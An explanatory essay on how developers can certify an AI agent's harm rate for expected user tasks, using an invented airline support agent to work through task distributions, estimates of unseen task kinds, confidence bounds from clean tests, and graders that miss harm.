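# Certifying that an AI agent is safe for the tasks its users are expected to give

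## What a safety guarantee tied to expected tasks says

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a booking system or a file store, and reading the results. Before releasing an agent, developers test it on the tasks they expect users to give. They can then issue a safety certificate, a written claim that the agent causes named harms in no more than a stated fraction of its tasks. The claim depends on conditions, chiefly that real users ask for roughly what the developers expected. Engineers have long made similar conditional claims about telephone software, self-driving cars and medical devices. Such claims are harder to uphold for agents because users can type any request, including one that leads the agent into situations the developers never tested.

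People use the word "agent" loosely. The software developer Simon Willison, who once collected 211 definitions of it, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, emphasizes in its post *Trustworthy agents* that the model chooses its own steps. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model outputs a structured request, ordinary code, not the model, carries it out, and the result comes back into the conversation.

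### An airline's support agent

Suppose an airline puts a support agent on its website. The agent can look up, change, cancel and refund bookings, and send messages. Customers give it 100,000 tasks a month, of which 50% are questions about flight status, 30% are rebooking requests, 15% are refund requests and 5% are cancellations. A task here means whatever the customer asks the agent to achieve, including any limits, as in "move me to Thursday, but only if it costs less than $100".

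This airline is invented, but researchers have built similar ones for testing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has thirteen tools, six of which can change the database, and a written policy to follow. A second language model plays the customer.

A harmful state is a situation that the certificate says the agent must not cause. The airline names two: an unauthorised cancellation or refund, and one customer's data sent to another person. Both need more definition than they seem to. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it, and to refuse whatever the policy forbids. A change is therefore authorised only if the customer confirms it and the airline permits it. *Formal Policy Enforcement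 for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes some awkward cases. A customer who booked by accident does not qualify for cancellation on that ground, even if they insist or call the accident a "change of plans". The same customer may still qualify if the ticket is in business class, the booking is less than a day old, or the airline cancelled the flight.

Sometimes the written rules don't settle whether an action is allowed. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the agent correctly refuses to change a basic economy ticket and offers to cancel it and book a new one. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists this as an ambiguity, because the policy bans changing the ticket but doesn't specify whether cancelling and rebooking counts as a change. Two testers could count different numbers of harms in the same conversation, so the airline has to settle the question before anyone starts counting.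 In what follows, a cancellation is authorised if the account holder confirmed that particular cancellation and the rules allowed it at the time, whatever the customer books next.

An agent can also disclose data to the wrong person while following its procedure. A support agent in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) accepts a matching email address and billing address as proof of identity before it considers a refund. An impostor might know both, and an agent that followed the identity check exactly would give them someone else's itinerary. The airline counts this as a harmful state because it defines harm by where the data went, not by whether the agent followed the procedure.

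An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of actions it takes on one task. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts these actions into reads, writes and communications. Looking up a booking is a read, cancelling it is a write, and telling the customer about it is a communication. An unauthorised cancellation changes the database, but a leak of private information may not. τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information, so a reply that also included another passenger's home address would still pass.

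A good success rate is therefore weak evidence of safety. Cao and colleagues re-examined τ-bench conversations by three models released in 2025 and found that 27–78% of the reported successes involved some breach of procedure. Those percentages are not harm rates, because a language model did the judging and many of the breaches were misstatements about policy or data, which the airline's certificate does not cover. None of the three models exposed personal data in these conversations. That is reassuring about τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, but it may not hold for requests from a real airline's customers.

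### The harm rate

An agent can handle the same task well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, because the model chooses its words partly at random and customers reply in different ways. Each task *g* therefore has a probability of harm, written *h*(*g*): the chance that the agent reaches a harmful state when a user gives it *g*. The task distribution *D* records which kinds of task users give and how often each occurs. The harm rate is the average of *h*(*g*) over tasks drawn from *D*:

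R(D) = Σ D(g) × h(g)

Here D(g) is the share of tasks that are *g*, and the sum runs over every task in the distribution. Reliability engineers have used nearly the same sum for decades. In the version Zhao (2026) describes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, the software responds to each demand in a fixed way, so each demand either fails or does not, and the sum is the total share of demands that fail. With a language model, each demand instead has a probability of failure between 0 and 1. Zhao also separates reliability from safety, since a system can make frequent errors without endangering anyone. R(D) uses the arithmetic of reliability but counts only the harmful states.

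The airline can work with four classes of task instead of thousands of individual ones. The harm rates in this table are assumed for the arithmetic.

| Class of task | Tasks per month | Assumed harm rate | Harmful outcomes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight status | 50,000 | 0.002% | 1 |
| Rebooking | 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 |
| Refunds | 15,000 | 0.04% | 6 |
| Cancellations | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 |
| All tasks | 100,000 | 0.02% | 20 |

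The flight status task has a harm rate above zero because the agent still has access to its cancellation tool while it answers a question about departure times. A state is reachable if the agent has any chance of bringing it about, given its task, tools and permissions, so a cancellation is reachable even during this task.

The formula gives a mistaken $40 refund the same weight as a leaked passport number. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual solution, which defines risk as severity multiplied by frequency, so that an assessor who holds severity fixed can limit risk by limiting frequency. The airline could set one bound for mistaken refunds and a much stricter one for leaks. For now, a single bound of 0.1%, or 100 harmful outcomes a month, is enough.

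A certificate needs a confidence level as well as a bound, because testers see only a sample of tasks. It also needs conditions and an expiry date, because the agent may change. Zhao's example claim concerns a customer-support model that answers billing questions. The operator accepts one version of the service for a described population of customers, one billing-dispute conversation at a time, only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of serious failure is below 2.5%. The acceptance lapses after a stated period or if the service changes too much.

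### Three claims that sound alike

A developer who announces a harm rate below 0.1% could mean any of the following.

- The average claim: over the expected tasks taken together, the harm rate is at most 0.1%. In symbols, R(D) ≤ 0.1%.
- The every-task claim: *h*(*g*) is at most 0.1% for each expected task separately.
- The any-task claim: *h*(*g*) is at most 0.1% for anything a user could ask, expected or not.

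The any-task claim implies the every-task claim, which implies the average claim, but neither implication holds in reverse. On the airline's figures, the average claim is true because the average harm rate is 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% bound. The every-task claim is false because cancellations have a harm rate of 0.2%.

Some tasks within a class can have a much higher harm rate than the class as a whole. Suppose that ten of the 5,000 monthly cancellations come from people who want to remove one traveller from a booking that somebody else made, and that the agent gets five of them wrong by cancelling the whole party's trip. The harm rate for those ten tasks is 50%. If the airline fixed the problem, its overall harm rate would fall from 0.020% to 0.015%. Even if all ten went wrong every month, they would contribute only 0.01 percentage points to the average. A test of 1,000 tasks drawn at random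 from the distribution would have about a 90% chance of including none of them.

If a class makes up a share *w* of all tasks and the average harm rate must stay below a bound *B*, the harm rate within that class can be as high as *B*/*w*, provided the other classes cause no harm. For cancellations, this limit is 0.1% / 5% = 2%. If *w* is smaller than *B*, the agent could fail on every task in the class and still meet the bound.

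There is some evidence that agents are this uneven. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed τ-bench's retail tasks about 61% of the time. From repeated runs, they estimated that the chance of eight attempts at the same task all succeeding was roughly 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, that figure would have been about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. These are rates of success, not harm, and newer models do far better, but it would be surprising if harm were spread evenly over tasks when success was not.

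The average claim is still useful to an airline, which needs to know about the 20 incidents a month to staff a complaints desk and set money aside for compensation. Weighting by use also keeps engineers from spending their time on faults that rarely cause failures. Zhao recounts an old study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. But the average is taken over all the airline's customers, and any one customer's rate may differ from it. Someone who often has to take one traveller off a booking that somebody else made has an even chance of an incident each time.

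The any-task claim is much stronger because it also covers unexpected tasks, which are tasks of a kind that the distribution does not include. For example, an office manager who means no harm might paste in the names of forty colleagues and ask the agent to "tidy up the duplicate bookings". Nobody at the airline thought of this, so the distribution gives the task no weight, and its harm rate could be 100% without changing R(D). Neither the average claim nor the every-task claim covers it.

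### Where the idea comes from

Reliability engineers have long used task distributions, which they call operational profiles. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, written at AT&T Bell Labs, defined an operational profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traced the concept to a 1987 book and explained that testing should be as realistic as possible so that the measured reliability reflects real use. Lecture slides by Musa (1999) show part of a profile for a call-forwarding service. A voice call that someone answers, with no pager involved, has probability 0.18, the same call unanswered has 0.17, and a fax has 0.15. The airline's 50, 30, 15 and 5% are the same kind of profile. Testing to a profile is efficient because it focuses on the most-used operations, but rare operations get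 the least testing, which is how ten dangerous cancellations a month go unnoticed.

The idea of a boundary comes from automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the industry's standard definition of the domain as the set of operating conditions a driving system is designed to handle. One example in Standardland's *ODD* is a vehicle that drives only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Such a domain lists conditions but not how often each occurs, so it fits a promise of safety everywhere inside the boundary, which is the driving counterpart of the every-task claim. The counterpart of the any-task claim is a promise of safety in the unlimited domain that *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* sets for level 5 vehicles, the highest grade of automation.

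Engineers of automated vehicles, however, also consider what happens outside the conditions a vehicle is designed for. Under guidance from the University of York, a manufacturer should show that the vehicle drives safely within those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, include the same requirement in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. One branch of the argument covers operation inside the defined context and another covers operation outside it. By that standard, a certificate that covers only the expected tasks is incomplete, because it leaves out how the agent behaves when given other tasks.

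Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending operational design domains to AI in general, because a general-purpose model with no defined envelope has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risks. For an agent, the equivalent of this domain is the deployment scope, which is the set of users, tasks, tools, permissions and settings for which the certificate is valid.

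Medical device law ties safety to what the manufacturer says the product is for. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the label, instructions, advertising and manufacturer's clinical evaluation help define a device's "intended purpose". Clinical evaluation checks that the device is safe when used as the manufacturer intended. The American rule in eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* requires directions that let a layperson use the device safely for its intended purposes, so the person relying on the device must be told how to use it safely and for what.

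The airline's customers can't tell from an empty text box which tasks are within the agent's deployment scope, whereas a driver can usually tell whether it is dark and a patient can read a leaflet. The agent may also accept a request from far outside that scope as readily as a question about gate numbers. The airline can truthfully state that fewer than one in a thousand of the tasks it expected end in harm, but a customer who sees only the words "certified safe" will probably think the agent is safe for any task. When is it honest to give a guarantee that holds only for expected tasks?

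## Describing the tasks users are expected to give

A guarantee about expected tasks means little until the developer writes down what those tasks are and how often users give them. The airline has to choose what to count, sort tasks into classes, estimate how common each class is, and note what is missing from its records. Any of these choices can change the harm rate on the certificate, even if the agent stays the same.

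### Tasks or conversations

The airline counts tasks, but it could count conversations. Suppose its 100,000 monthly tasks arrive in 80,000 conversations, because some customers check a flight and then ask to change it. If no conversation contains more than one harmful outcome, the same 20 incidents are 0.02% of tasks or 0.025% of conversations. A certificate that gives a percentage therefore needs to state the unit being counted.

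Tasks are easier to classify than conversations, because one conversation can include a status question, a rebooking and a refund. Harm that builds up over time is easier to notice in a whole conversation, as when a customer mentions two bookings early on and the agent later cancels the wrong one. Either unit needs a clear beginning and end. In Zhao's billing-support example, a conversation begins with a new dispute and ends with an adequate answer, a handover to staff, an abandoned chat or a preset length limit. The developer must also decide how to score each ending and what the model may remember afterwards.

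The airline keeps the task as its unit. A task starts when a customer states a new goal and ends when the agent completes it, refuses it or hands it over, or when the customer leaves. An unauthorised cancellation counts even if the customer leaves without noticing it.

The service in Zhao's example cannot change anything in a customer's account. For agents, Zhao adds, a description of use must also cover the state of the surrounding systems, the available tools and permissions, and when people step in. For example, the request "Cancel my flight" is riskier when the booking system returns out-of-date records.

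### Classes that predict risk

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, recommend grouping tasks of about equal difficulty into classes. They suggest sorting the tasks by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and whether the agent has the evidence it needs. For a safety certificate, the tasks in each class should carry about the same risk.

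The airline's cancellation class fails that test. Its harm rate is 0.2%, but would be 0.1% without the ten monthly requests to remove one traveller from somebody else's booking. The airline should put those ten requests in a separate class.

A feature is useful for describing tasks only if the developer can see it when a request arrives. Tunctürk and colleagues tested language models that read a regulator's web pages and list the official hazard statements for a chemical. They divided the chemicals into those with one hazard statement and those with several, which works for organising test results but not for sorting incoming requests, because the system hasn't yet found the hazard statements. The researchers note that a real deployment would need a stand-in, such as the size of the molecule.

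Task length is another candidate. Across 23,392 test episodes, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that agents' reliability fell faster than linearly as tasks grew more complex. Complexity depended on both duration and subject area. The airline cannot know in advance how long a task will take, but it can count the travellers and flights on the booking.

Two customers can also word the same task very differently. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. This shows how sensitive a model can be, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails in use, because customers may never write in the worst formats. Tests should still use the wordings customers choose, including typing errors and half-finished sentences.

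Finer classes describe risk better but leave fewer examples in each. Even a log of 3,000 tasks would probably contain none of the dangerous cancellations. Zhao advises using as much detail as the claim needs and the evidence can support, and collecting extra examples of rare but serious tasks. The airline should therefore keep dangerous cancellations as a separate class and test them deliberately, even though it can only guess how often they occur.

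### The same agent with different users

Suppose a second airline buys the same agent, with the same tools and rules. Its customers change their plans more often, so cancellations make up 15% of tasks instead of 5%, and flight status questions make up 40% instead of 50%. If each class of task has the same harm rate as at the first airline, the overall rate is 0.04%, twice the first airline's.

Zhao's main argument is that reliability depends on a system's users as well as the system itself. Two people can run the same software and see different failure rates because one triggers its faults more often. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure. A public benchmark score doesn't show how often particular users will trigger faults or what they will count as failures, because the benchmark's designers chose the questions for their own purposes, often to be difficult. The score can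 support a claim about real use only if someone shows how those questions relate to what users ask.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs correctly calculates its accuracy as 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs correctly calculates 86%. With Germany's ratio of roughly four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

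The same thing happens with language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests several models with a method called HIP-LLM. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on yes/no questions about short passages and 55.2% on reading questions from high-school exams. The paper then varies the assumed share of exam questions. The table shows the weighted averages of the two scores for GPT-4o and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%.

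| Assumed share of exam questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

Changing only the assumed mix moves GPT-4o's result by 28 percentage points and Sonnet 4.5's by about five. These mixes were illustrative, with the middle one following the sizes of the two question sets, and the authors warn against using such stand-ins for a real deployment. They also ran each question in a fresh session and exclude agents from the method's scope, because an agent's earlier actions affect its later ones. But the same weighting arithmetic applies to agents. The mix matters less when an agent performs evenly across classes, and the agents described so far perform unevenly.

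A vendor that sells one agent to ten airlines cannot give them all the same certificate, because each airline's customers bring a different mix of tasks. The vendor can share the harm rate for each class of task if the airlines' tools, rules and customers' ways of asking are similar enough. Each airline can then weight those rates by its own mix of tasks.

### Estimating the mix from logs

Suppose the airline has a log of 3,000 tasks, of which 150 are cancellations. The obvious estimate is 5%. Tunctürk and colleagues propose reporting a range, using a method called the imprecise Dirichlet model. If *m* of *M* logged tasks belong to a class, its expected share lies between

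m/(s + M) and (m + s)/(s + M)

Here *s* is the weight given to assumptions made before seeing the log. It works like adding *s* imaginary tasks to the log. The lower end of the range is the class's share if none of these tasks belong to it, and the upper end is its share if all of them do. With an empty log, the range runs from 0 to 100%. With *s* = 2, the range for the airline's cancellations is 150/3,002 to 152/3,002, or 5.00% to 5.06%.

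That range is too narrow because it covers only doubt about the starting assumptions, and chance also affects which tasks end up in the log. Even if the 3,000 tasks were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of cancellations would run from about 4.2% to 5.8%. The airline should use this wider interval, although it makes little difference here. If the extra cancellations replaced flight status questions, a share of 5.8% would raise the overall harm rate from 0.020% to only about 0.022%.

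Uncertainty about the mix mattered more in the chemical experiment. Three models voted on each answer, and Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that the vote would fail with a probability of 0.1–3.4% for chemicals with one hazard statement and 4.4–6.9% for the rest. When they fixed the share of single-statement chemicals at 20%, the range for the overall failure probability was 2.64 percentage points wide. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the range widened to 3.82 points, with its low end assuming a 35% share and its high end 5%. Most of the width still came from limited testing of the models. The case study used only nine chemicals, and they specified the mix themselves instead of estimating it from a log, so the figures illustrate the method but provide little evidence about other systems.

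Neither interval accounts for tasks that could not have entered the log. A log from March has no Christmas travel, and a log of web chats has no phone calls. For privacy reasons, the airline may have deleted conversations about medical needs. Customers who know that the current chatbot cannot handle group bookings will have stopped asking it for them. Zhao mentions similar gaps, including sparse records for important groups and feedback from only some users. A longer log of the same kind would narrow the intervals without filling any of these gaps, so the airline needs to list the gaps beside its estimates.

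### Kinds of task that nobody has logged

A log can also help estimate what share of future tasks will be of a kind it does not contain. Alan Turing developed the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the log, divided by the number of tasks in the log. If 30 of the airline's 3,000 logged tasks are each the only one of their kind, about 1% (30/3,000) of the next tasks will be of a kind never logged.

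*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why this works. If we remove one task from the log and treat it as a new arrival, it counts as new if no other task in the log is of its kind. If we do this for each task in turn, the share that count as new equals the share whose kind appears only once in the log.

Here, a kind of task is much narrower than a class. For example, removing one traveller from somebody else's booking is one kind within the cancellation class. Some new kinds will fit an existing class, but others, such as tidying up forty colleagues' "duplicate" bookings, will fit none.

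For the airline, 1% is large because its certificate allows a harm rate of only 0.1%. A harm rate of 10% among the unlogged kinds would reach that limit even if every other task were safe. For the estimate to fall below 0.1%, the log of 3,000 tasks could contain at most two that are the only one of their kind.

The estimate is also rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61 to 0.62 divided by the sample size. For 3,000 tasks, that means a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. The error is smaller for most distributions, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the unseen share can be relied on to have a small relative error, however long the log.

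A certificate needs an upper limit more than a best guess, and *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) proves one that is easy to calculate. The airline goes through its log in order and works out what share of the latest tasks were of a new kind when they arrived. The limit is twice that share plus a margin, which is about 0.9 percentage points for 1,000 tasks and 95% confidence. If 12 of the last 1,000 tasks were new, or 1.2%, the airline could claim that at most 3.3% of the next tasks will be of a kind it has never logged.

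Both calculations assume that the next task will come from the same customers in the same circumstances. A storm that grounds half the fleet, or a new route with unfamiliar visa rules, will bring new kinds of task faster than either figure suggests, so after launch the airline will have to keep monitoring what customers ask the agent to do.

They also assume that tasks arrive independently, so repeats can make the estimate far too low. Pananjady and colleagues describe a sequence that tends to stay on its current item before moving to another. Almost nothing appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is small even when the sequence has yet to reach most of the possible items. Customers behave a little like this when they rephrase a request that the agent misunderstood. Suppose 60 customers each made a different unusual request twice. The log then holds 60 more rare kinds of task, but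 none counts as a one-off because each appears twice. If the airline removes the repeats, it has 90 one-off tasks out of 2,940, and the estimate rises from 1% to 3.1%. Pananjady and colleagues correct for this by ignoring a task's near neighbours in the sequence when checking whether it is new. The airline could compare each task only with those of other customers on other days.

Finally, the airline has to decide what counts as a kind of task. Maurer's version counts a logged task as a one-off if it is further than some chosen distance from every other task. The estimate approaches 100% if that distance is tiny, because every new wording is then a new kind, and is zero if the distance is large, because every task then looks familiar. Software can measure how similar two requests are in meaning, but Zhao warns that similarity does not make them the same task. "Cancel my booking" and "cancel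 my sister's booking" are close in wording, yet the second may need another person's permission. The airline should define kinds by features that affect harm, such as who made the booking, who is asking and which tools the task needs. It should settle the definition before it counts, so that it cannot choose whichever one gives the best figure.

*STADS* (2018) applies the same estimate to software testing, where a program generates large numbers of inputs and looks for ones that make the software behave in new ways. The tester controls the source of the inputs and can keep generating them until new behaviors become rare. The airline doesn't have this control, because its customers decide what to type.

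### Drawing the boundary

A customer or an auditor cannot determine the limits of what a certificate covers from task frequencies alone. Several proposals instead start from the conditions in which a system is meant to work.

Khlaaf's proposed operational design domain for AI has five headings: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, legally protected characteristics, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through the combinations and ask what could go wrong in each. Every intended use needs its own assessment, just as aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. For the airline, assessors would list travel agents, relatives and impostors as well as account holders under people, and so would probably identify the customer who wants to change somebody else's booking. But Khlaaf leaves estimating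 likelihoods to other work, so the result is a list of hazards without a task distribution.

The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists 52 candidate uses of agents in finance, including dispute resolution, margin calls and mortgage origination. Each use has many variants, depending on the customers it serves, the sensitivity of the data, the cost of failure and the jurisdiction, and the authors expect the list to grow. A shared list would let two banks describe similar agents in the same words. The draft also requires a statement of what is out of scope. In one example, an agent that sorts alerts about possible money laundering is certified for two patterns of suspicious payments, and its profile excludes terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. This description is more useful to an auditor than the label "financial crime",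 but it also leaves out how often each use occurs.

Wiesbrock's method describes both which situations a system may face and how common they are. The developer starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things the system may encounter and their features, then adds how common each feature is and how features depend on one another, as weather depends on the season. An algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations, from which testers can draw representative cases. The airline could specify ticket types, booking sizes, languages and days until departure without estimating the probabilities of thousands of combinations by hand. However, Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains, and it is easier to list what may appear beside a railway than what people may type into a text box.

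### Before launch

A new agent has no logs of user requests, so the airline can start with call-centre records, emails and clicks on its website. But people may ask a chat agent for things they would never ask for on the phone. The airline can also use a language model to write varied test requests, but it can't learn from them how often customers will make such requests.

If the airline has no good evidence for a single figure, it can declare a range, as Zhao suggests, and calculate the harm rate for the worst mix within that range. Suppose it expects cancellations to make up at most 15% of tasks, refunds at most 25% and rebookings at most 40%. The worst mix reaches all three limits and leaves 20% for flight status questions. With the harm rates assumed earlier, the overall rate is 0.044%, still below the 0.1% bound. If all the other tasks were flight status questions, cancellations would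 have to make up about half of all tasks before the rate exceeded the bound. A mistake about the mix of known classes is therefore less dangerous to this certificate than omitting a class.

Only real use is likely to reveal the missing classes, so the next step is a limited pilot in which staff approve every change to a booking. The pilot should use ordinary customers, since employees and frequent flyers know the rules too well. A small pilot gives an unstable estimate of how common the unseen kinds of task are. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers, three of them the only one of their kind, which produces an estimate of 20%. One more or one fewer such answer would move the estimate by almost seven percentage points. In a sample of 3,000, the same change would move it by 0.03 percentage points.

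Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the mix separate from the test results, so the mix is easy to update. If the pilot shows that refunds are more common than expected, the airline can reweight its existing results without repeating the tests. But if the pilot reveals a class of task the airline had never considered, it has no results to reweight and must run tests on that class before certifying the agent.

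## Measuring how often the agent causes harm on those tasks

Once the airline knows its mix of tasks, it has to measure how often the agent causes harm on them. It can do this by running the agent on a sample of the tasks and counting the harmful outcomes. Because harm is rare, the count will often be zero, and the airline then needs to know how high the true rate of harm could still be.

### Tests that find no harm

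Suppose the airline draws tasks at random from its task distribution and runs the agent once on each, using a copy of the booking system that it restores after every run. Each test then ends in harm with probability R(D), the harm rate itself, even if a few tasks carry most of the danger. If the harm rate is *r*, the chance that *n* tests all end without harm is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%:

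(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Tests, all without harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful outcomes a month that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The airline's certificate therefore requires 3,000 tests with no harmful outcomes, and an agent that passes could still cause 100 harmful outcomes a month. The 95% refers to the testing procedure. If the true harm rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such 3,000-test runs would be free of harmful outcomes.

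A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. The airline's agent, with a harm rate of 0.02%, has only a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 tasks without causing harm. The airline could instead allow one harmful outcome in about 4,750 tasks, or two in about 6,300. Either rule supports the same 0.1% bound, and the agent's chance of passing rises to 75% under the first rule and 87% under the second. The airline must choose the rule before it starts testing. If it extends the test whenever the agent causes harm, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

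These figures come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives an exact bound for any number of failures. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses the same method to bound how reliably agents choose tools, pooling 1,000 trials for each figure. Some other formulas work poorly for rare harms. Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, propose several bounds for agents, including one from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. With 3,000 clean tests, their Hoeffding bound is 2.5%, 25 times the exact bound. They also propose using the 95th percentile of the risk scores seen in testing. If each test scores 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, that percentile is zero whenever fewer than 5% of tests end in harm, so it does not distinguish a harm rate of 0.02% from one of 2%.

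The 0.1% bound applies to the average over all tasks. A random sample of 3,000 contains only about 150 cancellations, and 150 clean tests bound the harm rate for cancellations at 2%. To show that every class is below 0.1%, the airline would need 3,000 clean tests in each of the four classes, or 12,000 in total. Its agent would almost certainly fail this test, because it is assumed to cause harm in 0.2% of cancellations.

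### Related tests

Developers often run an agent several times on each task in a fixed set. Suppose the airline has 300 different tasks and runs each one ten times. If one task in every thousand always ends in harm and the rest never do, the harm rate is 0.1%, but there is a 74% chance that the set of 300 contains no dangerous task. In that case, no run would end in harm, even if the airline ran each task ten thousand times. With 3,000 different tasks, the chance that the set contains no dangerous task falls to 5%.

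Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a correlation of 0.25 between the outcomes of runs on the same task, using 1,280 runs on 84 tasks from τ²-bench. To find the equivalent number of independent runs, they divide the number of runs by the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is roughly the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation. Their 1,280 runs are equivalent to about 257 independent runs. With the same correlation, the airline's 3,000 runs would be equivalent to about 920, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.33%. However, the correlation is for success, and harm could cluster more or less strongly.

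Gan and colleagues certified a different rate, which is how often an automatic judge wrongly decides whether an agent completed its task. On one set of web tasks, a certificate that treated all runs as independent exceeded its error limit in 17.5% of their checks, when it should have done so in at most 5%. Their remedy is to resample whole tasks instead of single runs and measure how much the error rate varies. This doesn't help if the agent caused no harm in any run, because no resample will contain harm either. The airline would do better to collect more tasks and run each once.

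Independence can fail in other ways. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, whereas bounds of this type require independent observations. Treating each whole task as one observation avoids the problem, as long as nothing carries over from one test to the next. An agent that remembers earlier customers, or a test database that keeps earlier changes, would make the tests dependent.

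An assessor who isn't sure that the tests are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. Salako and Zhao, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), use a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. In the extreme case, either every test fails or none does, so a system with a 0.1% failure rate has a 99.9% chance of passing every test, however many there are. They calculate the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's initial beliefs, including a 5% suspicion that results cluster in this way. As the system passes more tests without a failure, this confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero. Eventually, the suspicion that the tests are too easy, or that the grader misses failures, outweighs the evidence that the system is safe. Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability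 using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), describes situations in which a record with no failures gives less confidence than one with some failures.

### Graders that miss harm

The bound applies only to harm that the grader detects. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful outcomes, 3,000 tests with no detected harm bound the true harm rate at 0.125% instead of 0.1%, and if it catches half, the bound is 0.2%. Comparing the booking database before and after each task should reveal most unauthorised cancellations, provided the grader can also check what the customer agreed to. Leaks are harder to detect, because the grader has to read the agent's messages and determine who was entitled to the information.

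The airline can measure how often the grader misses harm by planting harmful conversations among the ordinary ones. If the grader catches all of 60 planted harms, it misses at most about 5% of harms of that kind, by the formula for clean tests. Allowing for those misses raises the bound on the harm rate only slightly, to about 0.105%. But the airline then relies on two statements that each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so its combined confidence is only 90%. The planted harms must also resemble real ones, which is hard to arrange for a harm nobody has seen.

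Language models often do this grading. Gan and colleagues cite earlier studies of live websites in which rule-based graders undercounted successes and language models overcounted them. In their own tests, four of six configurations of leading models were not reliable enough to take over any of the grading under the certificate. All the judges struggled with one set of code repairs, because hidden tests decided whether a repair worked and the agent's record did not include the results. A judge grading an airline's agent would have the same difficulty if a customer's right to change a booking depended on a document outside the conversation. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* adds that learned evaluators can make observations depend on one another, so that a system appears certified while it still violates its safety constraints.

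### New versions

If the agent fails the test and the airline rewrites its instructions, earlier clean results can't simply carry over. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure.

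Each retest also gives the agent another chance to pass by luck. An agent with a harm rate of exactly 0.1% passes the 3,000-task test about 5% of the time. If the airline tries 20 versions like that, each on fresh tasks, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the airline reuses the old tasks, it will also be testing the agent on the problems it has just fixed.

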